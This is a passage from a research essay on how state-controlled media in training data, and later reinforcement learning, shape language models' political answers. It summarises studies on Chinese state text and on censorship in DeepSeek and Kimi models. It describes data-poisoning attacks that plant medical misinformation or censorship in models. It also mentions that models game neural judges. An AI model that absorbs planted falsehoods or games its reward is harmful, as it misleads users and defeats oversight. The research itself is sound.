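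Commercial developers rarely publish their corpora, so the researchers looked for traces of state text in finished models. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first half, and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, and completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web at rates that were no higher. These results make it very probable that the models had trained on state-coordinated media. They don't measure how much of the official line a model has absorbed, because models memorise only a small part of their training text and the researchers chose phrases that were likely to be memorable.

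### An experiment with Llama 2

To find out whether this text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the next-token training of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date;
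- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX.

Every copy then received the same English fine-tuning so that it could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about Chinese politics, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of a Llama 2 without the extra Chinese training, and chose the one more favourable to China.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's copy gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of questions in Chinese. Two equally favourable models would each score 50%. All three kinds of text raised the score, so part of the change came from training on more Chinese text. But the scripted articles raised it most, more than other state-controlled news about similar events. Before the extra training, the model answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China an autocratic country. After 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy, while the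 copy trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

The 80% is a share of comparisons won, like the paired comparisons in Krestnikov's early experiments, and doesn't show how far each answer moved. The order of training may also have exaggerated the effect, because the copies were trained on the state articles last and later documents tend to influence a model more. Commercial developers mix such text with their other training data. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers, the researchers advise caution for this reason. They also repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1.

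This is still the strongest causal evidence in the six studies, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and then measured the answers. Training on Chinese articles changed the model's answers most in Chinese and next most in Japanese and other languages that share written characters with Chinese, but it also changed answers in English.

### Commercial models in different languages

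If commercial models have absorbed the Chinese official line, their answers should reflect it more when users write in Chinese, since a model draws more on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so a generally more positive tone in Chinese does not explain the result.

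When another model judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger difference. The judge found the Chinese answer more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. This fits the theory, because a larger model can reproduce its corpus more closely, but the support is weak because the models also differed in their post-training. The Chinese answers were also more favourable when the researchers used questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

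The sixth study covered 37 other countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in the country itself, so its own media probably supply much of the text about its politics. Waight and colleagues asked four models, in both the national language and English, about each country's leaders and institutions. The less free the press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the one in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so.

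This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, in how much their citizens publish online and perhaps in what those citizens think of their government. The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear there, so a generally kinder tone in some languages can't explain it. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the models had read more praise of the government or just less criticism.

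The companies had retired most of the models in the article by the time Nature published it, so Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase-completion test and both language comparisons on current models. Good Authority reports the same relationship with press freedom in a new audit of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. All these repeats used finished models, so the evidence on cause still comes from the two Llama models.

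### Favourability and falsehood

Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were, and a favourable answer may be true. "Moscow handed over documents on Katyn in 1990" and "The Germans shot the prisoners" both reflect well on the Soviet government, but only the first is true. A judge who only has to pick the more favourable of two answers has no reason to treat them differently. The question about autocracy also mixes facts with a judgment about what counts as a democracy. The six studies therefore show that official text changes the overall picture a model gives of a government, but they don't measure how often models repeat official falsehoods.

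To measure that rate, researchers would need questions with known answers, such as how much Argentine prices rose in 2010. Comparing languages would not help much here, because people in about twenty other countries write in Spanish, and their newspapers had no reason to protect Argentina's figures. English text likewise contains both the American claim about Iraq's weapons and the report that refuted it. When Waight and colleagues asked models about the United States and Britain, they found no clear difference between English and Chinese answers. A state probably has the most influence on models when almost everyone who writes its language lives under its censorship.

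### Planted medical falsehoods

Medicine offers a more direct test because researchers know which claims are false. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training corpus, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one version of the attack used 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation that cost five dollars to generate. The articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

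Such a tiny share of the corpus can have an effect because it may be a much larger share of the text on one subject. If the 100 billion tokens included 10 million about vaccines, another million would make up about 9% of the training text on the subject. The modest increase in harmful content also makes sense, because accurate texts about vaccines still outnumbered the false ones.

A government that controls the press can go further than this attacker by also removing accurate texts. The medical study did not test removal, but it shows that a model can pick up false claims from a small amount of text in its corpus, without any instruction to believe them.

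### Models that read only old text

Other researchers have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931. The English-language books, newspapers, patents and court cases in its corpus total 260 billion tokens, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Vintage models come closer than any others to showing what a model learns from a closed corpus, because their training text contains no later corrections.

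In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then measured how improbable short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 were under this model and several others, using the next-token loss from the previous section, converted to bits and divided by the length of the text. The historical models' loss rose on events after their cut-off, while the loss stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1, whose training text covered the whole period.

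A model trained on historical texts has to guess about anything those texts never mention. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and the model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", a fluent guess in the language of the period.

It is hard to keep all outside text out of a corpus. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie can name the American president of 1936, although its corpus should end in 1930. Some later text must have got in, or the model learned the fact in post-training. Either way, very little text may be enough to teach a fact that nothing else in the corpus contradicts.

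Historical models also show how easily style can distort a test of belief. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, scored models partly on the probability they gave to authentic answers from the period. Talkie's base model did best in every category. Some modern models did worse than chance on the longer answers because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than the authentic wording. The order changed when the models wrote their own answers. Talkie's base model scored 20.3 on knowledge questions, while the modern Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 94.4. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to a Soviet sentence about Katyn and a modern one could similarly measure its familiarity with Soviet prose rather than whom it blames.

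None of these experiments shows whether a historical model repeats the official falsehoods of its time. TypewriterLM's test, for example, measures a model's familiarity with real events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a cut-off, mentions another team's study of whether that team's own model could separate real events from invented ones. That study comes closer, but an invented event differs from a claim that a government has repeated for years.

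Ranke-4B, a family of historical models, could allow a more direct test. Luo and colleagues report cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and the German and Soviet accounts of Katyn date from 1943 and 1944. If the training corpus for the version with the 1946 cut-off includes newspapers from those years, researchers could ask that model who shot the officers and compare its answer with how often each account appears in the corpus. Telling an ordinary model to answer as if it lived in 1946 wouldn't provide the same evidence, because *Time Machine Experiments* warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge.

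### The corpus or the developer?

A finished model also reflects its developer's choices in post-training. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four models from China with five from the United States. Their 145 questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put nearly every question to each model 100 times. They classed an answer as "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. For instance, an answer about Gao Yu had to include that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

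For questions in Chinese, the results were as follows. The published inaccuracy rates appear to count refusals among the responses, so the last column recalculates them for the answers each model actually gave:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60.2% | 8.3% | about 21% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36.5% | 22.6% | about 36% |
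| Ernie Bot (China) | 32.0% | 17.7% | about 26% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 9.9% | 8.6% | about 10% |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2.4% | 10.0% | about 10% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0.0% | 8.0% | about 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0.0% | 6.2% | about 6% |

ChatGLM was about as accurate as GPT-4, so Chinese origin did not by itself make a model inaccurate. BaiChuan looks accurate in the third column mainly because it refused to answer so often. Small differences in accuracy are unreliable because the automatic accuracy check agreed with human judges only 83% of the time.

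Some of the inaccurate answers followed the official line and others didn't. One Chinese model's description of China's internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the national blocking system, and said that the government manages the internet according to law. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. No Chinese official claims this, and the error looks more like TimeCapsule's answer about computers, a guess about a subject on which the model had too little training text. Censorship can make a model wrong without teaching it the state's version, and an inaccuracy rate counts both kinds of error together.

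#### The argument from language

Pan and Xu compared questions asked in Chinese and English to estimate how much of the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models came from training text. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, they reasoned, models should refuse more often in Chinese. All the models did, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu concluded that biases in the training data could not explain the whole difference, though they may explain part of it.

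This inference assumes that a question in English mostly avoids the influence of a Chinese corpus, which may be wrong. Chinese developers may choose different English text than American developers do, for example by leaving out articles about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A model trained on such a corpus would know little about the subject in either language. In the Llama 2 experiment, Chinese articles also changed the model's answers in English. In both cases, the corpus could cause a large gap between models from different countries but only a small one between languages.

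The questions also differ in wording between languages. Pan and Xu ask about the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese but "the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English, and about the "three years of difficulty", an official expression, in Chinese but "the Great Chinese Famine" in English. A model that avoids sensitive subjects may be more likely to refuse a question that mentions a "massacre" than one that mentions an "incident". This would raise the number of refusals in English and make the difference between languages look smaller than it is.

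There is better evidence that developers cause many of the refusals. GPT-4o gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English in the audit by Waight and colleagues, and it completed some of the state's phrases from memory. Yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions at its most predictable setting, so training on some Chinese state text doesn't by itself make a model refuse. The narrower gap on the 30 less sensitive questions also suggests that developers are responsible, because a general lack of skill or money would have affected those questions too.

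Timing is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain the difference. Some refusals may come from filters outside the model rather than from its weights. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's website sometimes deleted a whole conversation after a sensitive question, which suggests that Chinese companies also use such filters.

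The two research teams mostly measured different things. Pan and Xu found the most refusals on democratic movements and ethnic conflicts, which the Chinese state tries to keep people from discussing, and very few on leaders and policies. Waight and colleagues found that official text shifted a model's answers about leaders and institutions. Plausibly, the corpus has a large influence on tone where the state publishes a great deal, while developers make models refuse where it forbids discussion. Developers may also affect tone. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1's Chinese answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of questions, although this gap could come from the corpus, post-training or both.

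Asking the same Chinese model equivalent questions in both languages, before and after post-training, would separate these causes better. If the model already gave the official account before post-training, the corpus would be responsible. If it gave an accurate account before post-training and refused to answer afterward, the developer would have changed what the model asserts, but perhaps not its working belief.

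### Legal rules on training data

Chinese law gives developers a reason to choose their training text with politics in mind. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require companies to ensure their training data are lawful, as Pan and Xu explain. Article 4 tells services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image. Companies must also screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this registration.

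The regulator also acts on training data directly. In its public account of a campaign against the misuse of AI between April and July 2025, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. It didn't name the sources or specify whether any were in English. Still, the campaign makes the objection to Pan and Xu's language comparison more plausible, because a company that has to answer for all its training data has good reason to check the English part too.

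The standard in these rules is lawfulness, and an accurate text can be unlawful. A developer who filtered its corpus under the ban on harming the nation's image might delete a true report of a massacre and keep a false denial. The resulting model would tend to repeat the denial, even without post-training to follow the official line.

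## Does reinforcement learning on mathematics and code correct political falsehoods?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does not directly train a model to reject political falsehoods, because they almost never affect whether a solution is correct. The score is hard for a government to influence, since filling newspapers with a false account of Katyn doesn't make a faulty program pass its tests. But any correction of political falsehoods would have to come indirectly, through a general improvement in the model's reasoning. There is little evidence that this happens, and no published experiment appears to isolate the effect.

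### The policy-gradient update

A policy gradient is the rule by which reinforcement learning makes better attempts more likely. For a problem x with G attempts y₁ to y_G, it changes the weights θ in proportion to

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gave to attempt i, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. Aᵢ is the advantage, which measures how far the attempt's reward was above the average for the group:

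Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

An attempt with an above-average reward becomes more likely, and one with a below-average reward becomes less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this advantage to train its reasoning model R1, as it explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its full method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, also limits how much a single update can change the model. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each problem. If 4 are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is 0.

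### Claims that have no bearing on the score

A solution to an algebra problem doesn't mention the Katyn massacre, so the update contains no term for the probability of "Germans" or "Soviets" as the culprit. Even if the claim did appear, the increases and decreases in its probability would cancel out as long as it didn't affect the score.

Suppose a model begins every solution with an irrelevant remark about Katyn, naming the Soviets 5% of the time and the Germans 95%. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the remark shares the fate of the algebra that follows it. When the model has written "Soviets", the update changes that word's raw score by an amount proportional to 0.95A. When it has written "Germans", the change is proportional to −0.05A. If the algebra is equally likely to be right in both cases, the average advantage A is the same, and the expected change is

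A (0.05 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.

In any one batch, "Soviets" may happen to precede more correct solutions than "Germans" does, and training would then make "Soviets" slightly more likely. The opposite may happen in the next batch. This noise is as likely to strengthen the falsehood as to weaken it.

A few mathematics problems involve official figures, but their answer keys are normally calculated from those figures. Suppose a problem states that a basket of food in Buenos Aires cost 100 pesos last year and that inflation was 8%, then asks for the new price. The key gives 108 pesos. If the 8% was a false official figure and a model used 20% instead, it would answer 120 pesos and lose the reward. Likewise, a program that plots Argentina's official price index passes its tests if it plots the false numbers correctly. In such cases the reward depends on whether the answer follows from the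 premises, so a model that corrects a false premise does worse.

### Could careful reasoning carry over?

Training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions about history, so it could change those answers even though they are never scored. The optimistic view is that it teaches a habit of checking. DeepSeek trained one version of its model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and found that it began to re-examine its steps and try alternative approaches without having seen examples of this in post-training. Its use of the word "wait" also rose suddenly at one point in training. A model that applied the same habit to Katyn might check the Soviet claim that the prisoners were alive until autumn 1941 against the fact that their letters stopped in spring 1940.

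Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could most plausibly correct a false official claim when the training corpus already contains evidence against it. Next-token prediction does little to make a model reconcile memoirs with schoolbooks, but a model that writes out its reasoning could compare them and detect the conflict.

However, without outside documents, a model cannot check a historical claim the way it checks a calculation. It can redo a sum from the beginning and get an independent result, but it can only re-examine who shot the officers by recalling more of its corpus. If every surviving text blames Germany, this only adds detail to the false account. Rewards for correct mathematics also provide no information about which historical sources to trust.

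### What DeepSeek rewarded

R1-Zero would be a good model for testing the idea, because its training included little besides reasoning tasks. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, and trained it with two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge, because models tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

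If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code corrected political falsehoods, R1-Zero should repeat fewer of them than V3-Base. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, or any other test of R1-Zero on political questions, although DeepSeek released its R1 models openly.

Published tests concern R1 instead, which had much more training. DeepSeek again started from V3-Base, but first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and fine-tuned the model again on a mixture of reasoning and other material. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version of the report, that material included data from the post-training of V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model. A last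 stage of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety during its final 400 steps.

Unlike the mathematics rewards, these last two rewards could affect a political answer directly. To build the helpfulness reward, DeepSeek asked V3 to compare pairs of answers and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek instructed V3 to write its own answer first, then identify and correct mistakes in the other two. It repeated each comparison four times to reduce random error, but repetition can't remove an error that V3 makes every time, such as accepting a false official claim it has learned.

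DeepSeek based the safety reward on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under guidelines set in advance. Chinese law requires developers to screen out unlawful political content, so the guidelines probably covered some political answers. If they did, R1's answers on Chinese politics reflect a reward for compliance as well as the rewards for mathematics.

### Mathematical skill without political change

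Several experiments suggest that a model's mathematical skill and its political answers can change almost independently. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English-language questions that R1 censored, either by refusing to answer or by giving a stock answer favourable to China. They had already discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. Almost all of R1's censored responses were stock answers. V3 censored about 13% of the same questions. Six smaller models, fine-tuned by DeepSeek on about 800,000 examples to give them R1's reasoning skills, censored 0.3% or less.

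Naseh and colleagues selected questions that R1 had failed, which exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that on a different set of sensitive questions, used by the search company Perplexity, R1 censored about 85% and V3 about 73%. The smaller models are more informative because they acquired much of R1's skill in mathematics but almost none of its political behaviour, so learning to reason doesn't necessarily produce censorship. But they started from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama rather than from V3-Base, so their low censorship rates don't show that training on mathematics removed any censorship.

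Naseh and colleagues then tried to add censorship to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, mixed with up to 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored 81.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% for a model fine-tuned on only the worked examples. On the AIME, it solved 20.0% of the problems and the other model solved 16.7%, a difference of one problem in 30.

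To remove R1's censorship, Perplexity trained it further on 40,000 prompts about 300 censored topics. Perplexity found no censorship in the new version's answers to its test questions. The new version scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 80.96% for the original. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes similar results from a group that edited the weights most closely linked to censorship.

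The policy gradient can favor one version of a model over another only if they earn different rewards. A version that repeats the official line on Taiwan and a version that doesn't would earn nearly the same reward on mathematics, so mathematics training would barely favor either. R1 also usually skipped its written reasoning on the censored questions, so its checking habits had little chance to help. All of these tests measure what the model asserts, and an uncensored answer may still be inaccurate.

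### CAISI's comparison of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce, has measured both skills and political answers in some of the same models. Its political measure is the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a set of questions. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the following scores, in percent, alongside those of three earlier DeepSeek models:

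| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |
| Code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| General knowledge, many languages (MMMLU) | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |

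R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, did better than R1 on every test here except the last, and on two further tests of computer security. It was also the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking, an even stronger model, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same share as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

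Kimi agreed with more than three times as many talking points in Chinese as in English, although it uses the same weights for both languages. This is a further reason to doubt that mathematical training had corrected the false claims, because a correction should have appeared in both languages.

An earlier CAISI evaluation, from September 2025, used fewer questions, so its scores are not comparable with the later ones. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that it used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1's answers agreed with 5% of the misleading talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, while American models' answers agreed with 2% to 3%. One of those American models, GPT-5, scored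 91.9% on the OTIS-AIME problems. Models that were strong at mathematics therefore showed both low and high agreement, depending on where they came from.

#### Limits of the comparison

None of this is a controlled test of mathematics training, because the models also differ in their corpora, fine-tuning and safety rewards. Any of these differences could hide a small improvement due to mathematics. A developer can also improve a model's reasoning and restrict its political answers in the same update, as may have happened with R1-0528. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that earlier versions of R1 had sometimes tried to answer sensitive questions in depth, while the new one was "unabashedly compliant" and often answered with political slogans. The report took this as a sign that DeepSeek was standardising the answers. If so, political post-training caused the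 increase in censorship that coincided with the gains in mathematics.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to assess "adversary" AI systems. When CAISI released its September 2025 findings, the Secretary of Commerce said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That interest doesn't make the scores wrong, and the China Media Project and Naseh and colleagues independently found the same kind of behaviour. But it does affect what the scores cover. They measure Chinese talking points, so a model that repeated the false American claim of 2002 about Iraq's weapons would not score any worse.

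CAISI's May 2026 report on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, covers nine benchmarks of mathematics, software, science, computer security and abstract reasoning. The model solved 97% of the OTIS-AIME problems, far more than R1-0528 had, but the report does not repeat the earlier measure of agreement with official talking points.

### Can mathematics training increase factual errors?

Better reasoning may not even bring better answers about ordinary facts. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared models that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning, or had learned to imitate one that had, with similar models that had not. They used three tests of factual accuracy. TruthfulQA, the test of common human falsehoods mentioned earlier, is the closest of the three to the problem of official claims. HaluEval-QA asks a model to tell a correct answer from an invented one, and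 HalluQA resembles TruthfulQA but is in Chinese. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for two pairs of models, with the reasoning model second in each pair:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| HaluEval-QA | 70.6 | 51.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| HalluQA | 59.1 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 56.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three, although it scored about twice as high on the 2024 AIME. In contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was more accurate than GPT-4o on all three. More reasoning training therefore does not always lower factual accuracy, and the outcome may depend on developers' other choices.

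Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and found that most of R1's errors came from wrong steps in its reasoning. They attribute this to rewards that depend only on the final answer. A solution that contains a false statement but still reaches the right answer receives full reward, so training reinforces the false statement along with the rest of the solution.

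They also give three mathematical reasons. When correct answers are rare, most updates are zero and a few are very large, which makes training unstable. The model has to keep trying varied outputs to find the rare correct ones, and this raises the risk of invented statements. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so the policy gradient is zero and the model does not change.

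The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The worst scores belong to some of the smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, which had no reinforcement learning of their own. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, answered 6.9% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully. Training a model to imitate long chains of reasoning can apparently lower truthfulness as much as reinforcement learning does, or more. The HaluEval-QA scores also need careful interpretation. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 29.6%, although guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so its score probably reflects failures other than ignorance, such as answers in the wrong form.

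Li and Ng improved accuracy by adding a reward for reasoning steps that agreed with reference documents, so training a model to reason does not have to make it less factually accurate. However, their reward covers more than mathematics and depends on what the documents say.

### Rewards for correct facts

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of facts when it rewards correct factual answers directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions and rewarded only a correct final answer. The models had to answer without written reasoning. The test excluded questions about any fact that appeared in training, so a model could not do well just by memorising the training answers. On average, accuracy rose by about 27% relative to its starting point. Llama 3.1 went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural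 Questions, a set of real search queries.

Before training, the models could usually produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. Training mostly made them more likely to give that answer on the first attempt, rather than teaching them new facts. The gain was negligible on SimpleQA, a harder test on which the models rarely produced the right answer before training.

Rewarding correct answers can counter an official falsehood if the model still sometimes gives the true answer. Suppose a model correctly names the Soviets as the killers at Katyn in 5% of its attempts, and training rewards that answer. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, so training would soon have a true answer to reinforce. If the model names the Soviets once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 1.6% per group. If censorship has reduced the rate to zero,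 there will be no true answer to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning can work even when a model rarely produces the correct answer. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, about 18% of the training data consisted of questions that the model had failed to answer correctly in 128 attempts. Training on those questions alone produced about 83% of the full gain, because the correct answer occasionally appeared during training and the reward then made it more likely. Choosing the most common of 32 answers helped much less, which suggests that reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the model's most common answer.

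It is less clear whether practice on neutral facts would improve a model's answers about Katyn. The gains did extend to new questions and other general-knowledge datasets, so the models had learned something general about choosing among their possible answers. But wrong answers to trivia are often scattered guesses, while the official account of Katyn was one consistent answer repeated in thousands of documents. No one has yet shown that the gains extend to falsehoods of that kind.

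If the answer key came from Soviet schoolbooks, the same procedure would push the probability of "Germans" from 95% towards 100% and remove the dissenting account that next-token prediction had preserved.

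## Does acting in an environment expose a false claim?

Acting in an environment can expose a false claim if the agent's success depends on whether the claim is true. A household budget in Buenos Aires depends on real prices, so a model that plans with an understated official inflation rate will run short of money. Budgeting would not expose a false claim about who shot the prisoners at Katyn, because the answer doesn't affect the budget. Even for Argentina the correction would probably be weak, because developers train agents mainly on software, web searches and simulated office work. Few of those tasks depend on whether a state-endorsed claim is true, and in the simulated ones the developers supply the facts.

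### How an agent differs from a problem solver

A model that solves a set problem finds the premises in the question and gives one answer, while an agent works over many steps. At each step it runs a command, opens a web page or places an order, and reads the result before choosing its next action.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of training, defines an environment as a system whose full state the agent cannot see. At each step, the agent gets an observation and chooses an action based on everything it has observed so far. The current state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

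In the Argentine case, shop prices are part of the environment's state, while the official bulletin is only an observation. An agent can read "8%" in the bulletin and plan accordingly, but its shopping bill will depend on the prices shops actually charge. In the previous section's arithmetic problem, by contrast, the 8% was a premise, and the answer key was calculated from it.

### The expected penalty

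The pressure that agent training puts on a false claim is roughly a product:

expected penalty = f × L × c.

Here f is the share of training tasks whose outcome depends on the claim, L is the average reward an agent loses on such a task by acting on the claim, and c is the chance that training traces the failure to the claim.

#### The loss from acting on the claim

Suppose a household's food cost 100 pesos last year. An agent that expects 8% inflation sets aside 108 pesos for the same food this year. Prices actually rise by 20%, so the food costs 120 pesos, and the agent can buy only 108/120, or 90%, of what the household needs. If the reward is the share of the food it buys, L is 0.10. If the agent fixed its budget three years ahead, the error would compound, and in the third year it could buy only 0.9³, or 73%, of the food.

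The loss also depends on how the task is set up. With an all-or-nothing reward, the agent would lose the whole reward for being 12 pesos short. If it routinely added a safety margin of 12%, it would have 121 pesos and lose nothing. An agent that can look up shop prices before it commits any money may also lose nothing. Training would then reward it for looking up prices, which is useful but doesn't require it to learn that the official figure is false.

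#### How often a task turns on the claim

Suppose one training task in 10,000 depends on Argentine inflation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training on batches of 1,568 prompts, so such a task would appear about once every six batches. With a reward loss of 0.10 and an even chance of tracing the failure, the expected penalty would be 0.0001 × 0.10 × 0.5, or five millionths of the maximum reward per task. The three numbers in this calculation are invented, but they show how much a subject's rarity can weaken the signal.

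For Katyn, f is practically zero, so the sizes of L and c don't matter. The same is now true of Iraq's weapons, because no one still sends inspectors to look for the stockpiles.

#### Tracing the failure

An agent that runs out of money may have misjudged inflation, bought the wrong brand or added up the bill incorrectly. The reward alone doesn't show which. Attempts in MiMo-V2.6's training were each roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, and a line that sets inflation at 8% would be only a few tokens.

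Training can single out the inflation assumption if some attempts assume 20% and succeed more often than those that assume 8%. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 sampled 16 attempts at each prompt, and their software discards the group if all 16 fail.

Developers also remove tasks that look too hard. DeepSeek kept a simulated task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, heard of similar limits, such as one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, but the model may instead be making the same mistake every time, as it might with a falsehood that its training corpus repeated thousands of times. If a model used the true inflation rate in one attempt in a thousand, a task that required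 the true rate would have only about a 10% chance of passing DeepSeek's filter.

Checking the graders carries a similar risk. For office tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* describes a reviewing agent that reads attempts and relaxes grading criteria that reject valid solutions. A reviewer that had learned the 8% figure from the same corpus could mistake an accurate grader for a faulty one.

### Real and simulated environments

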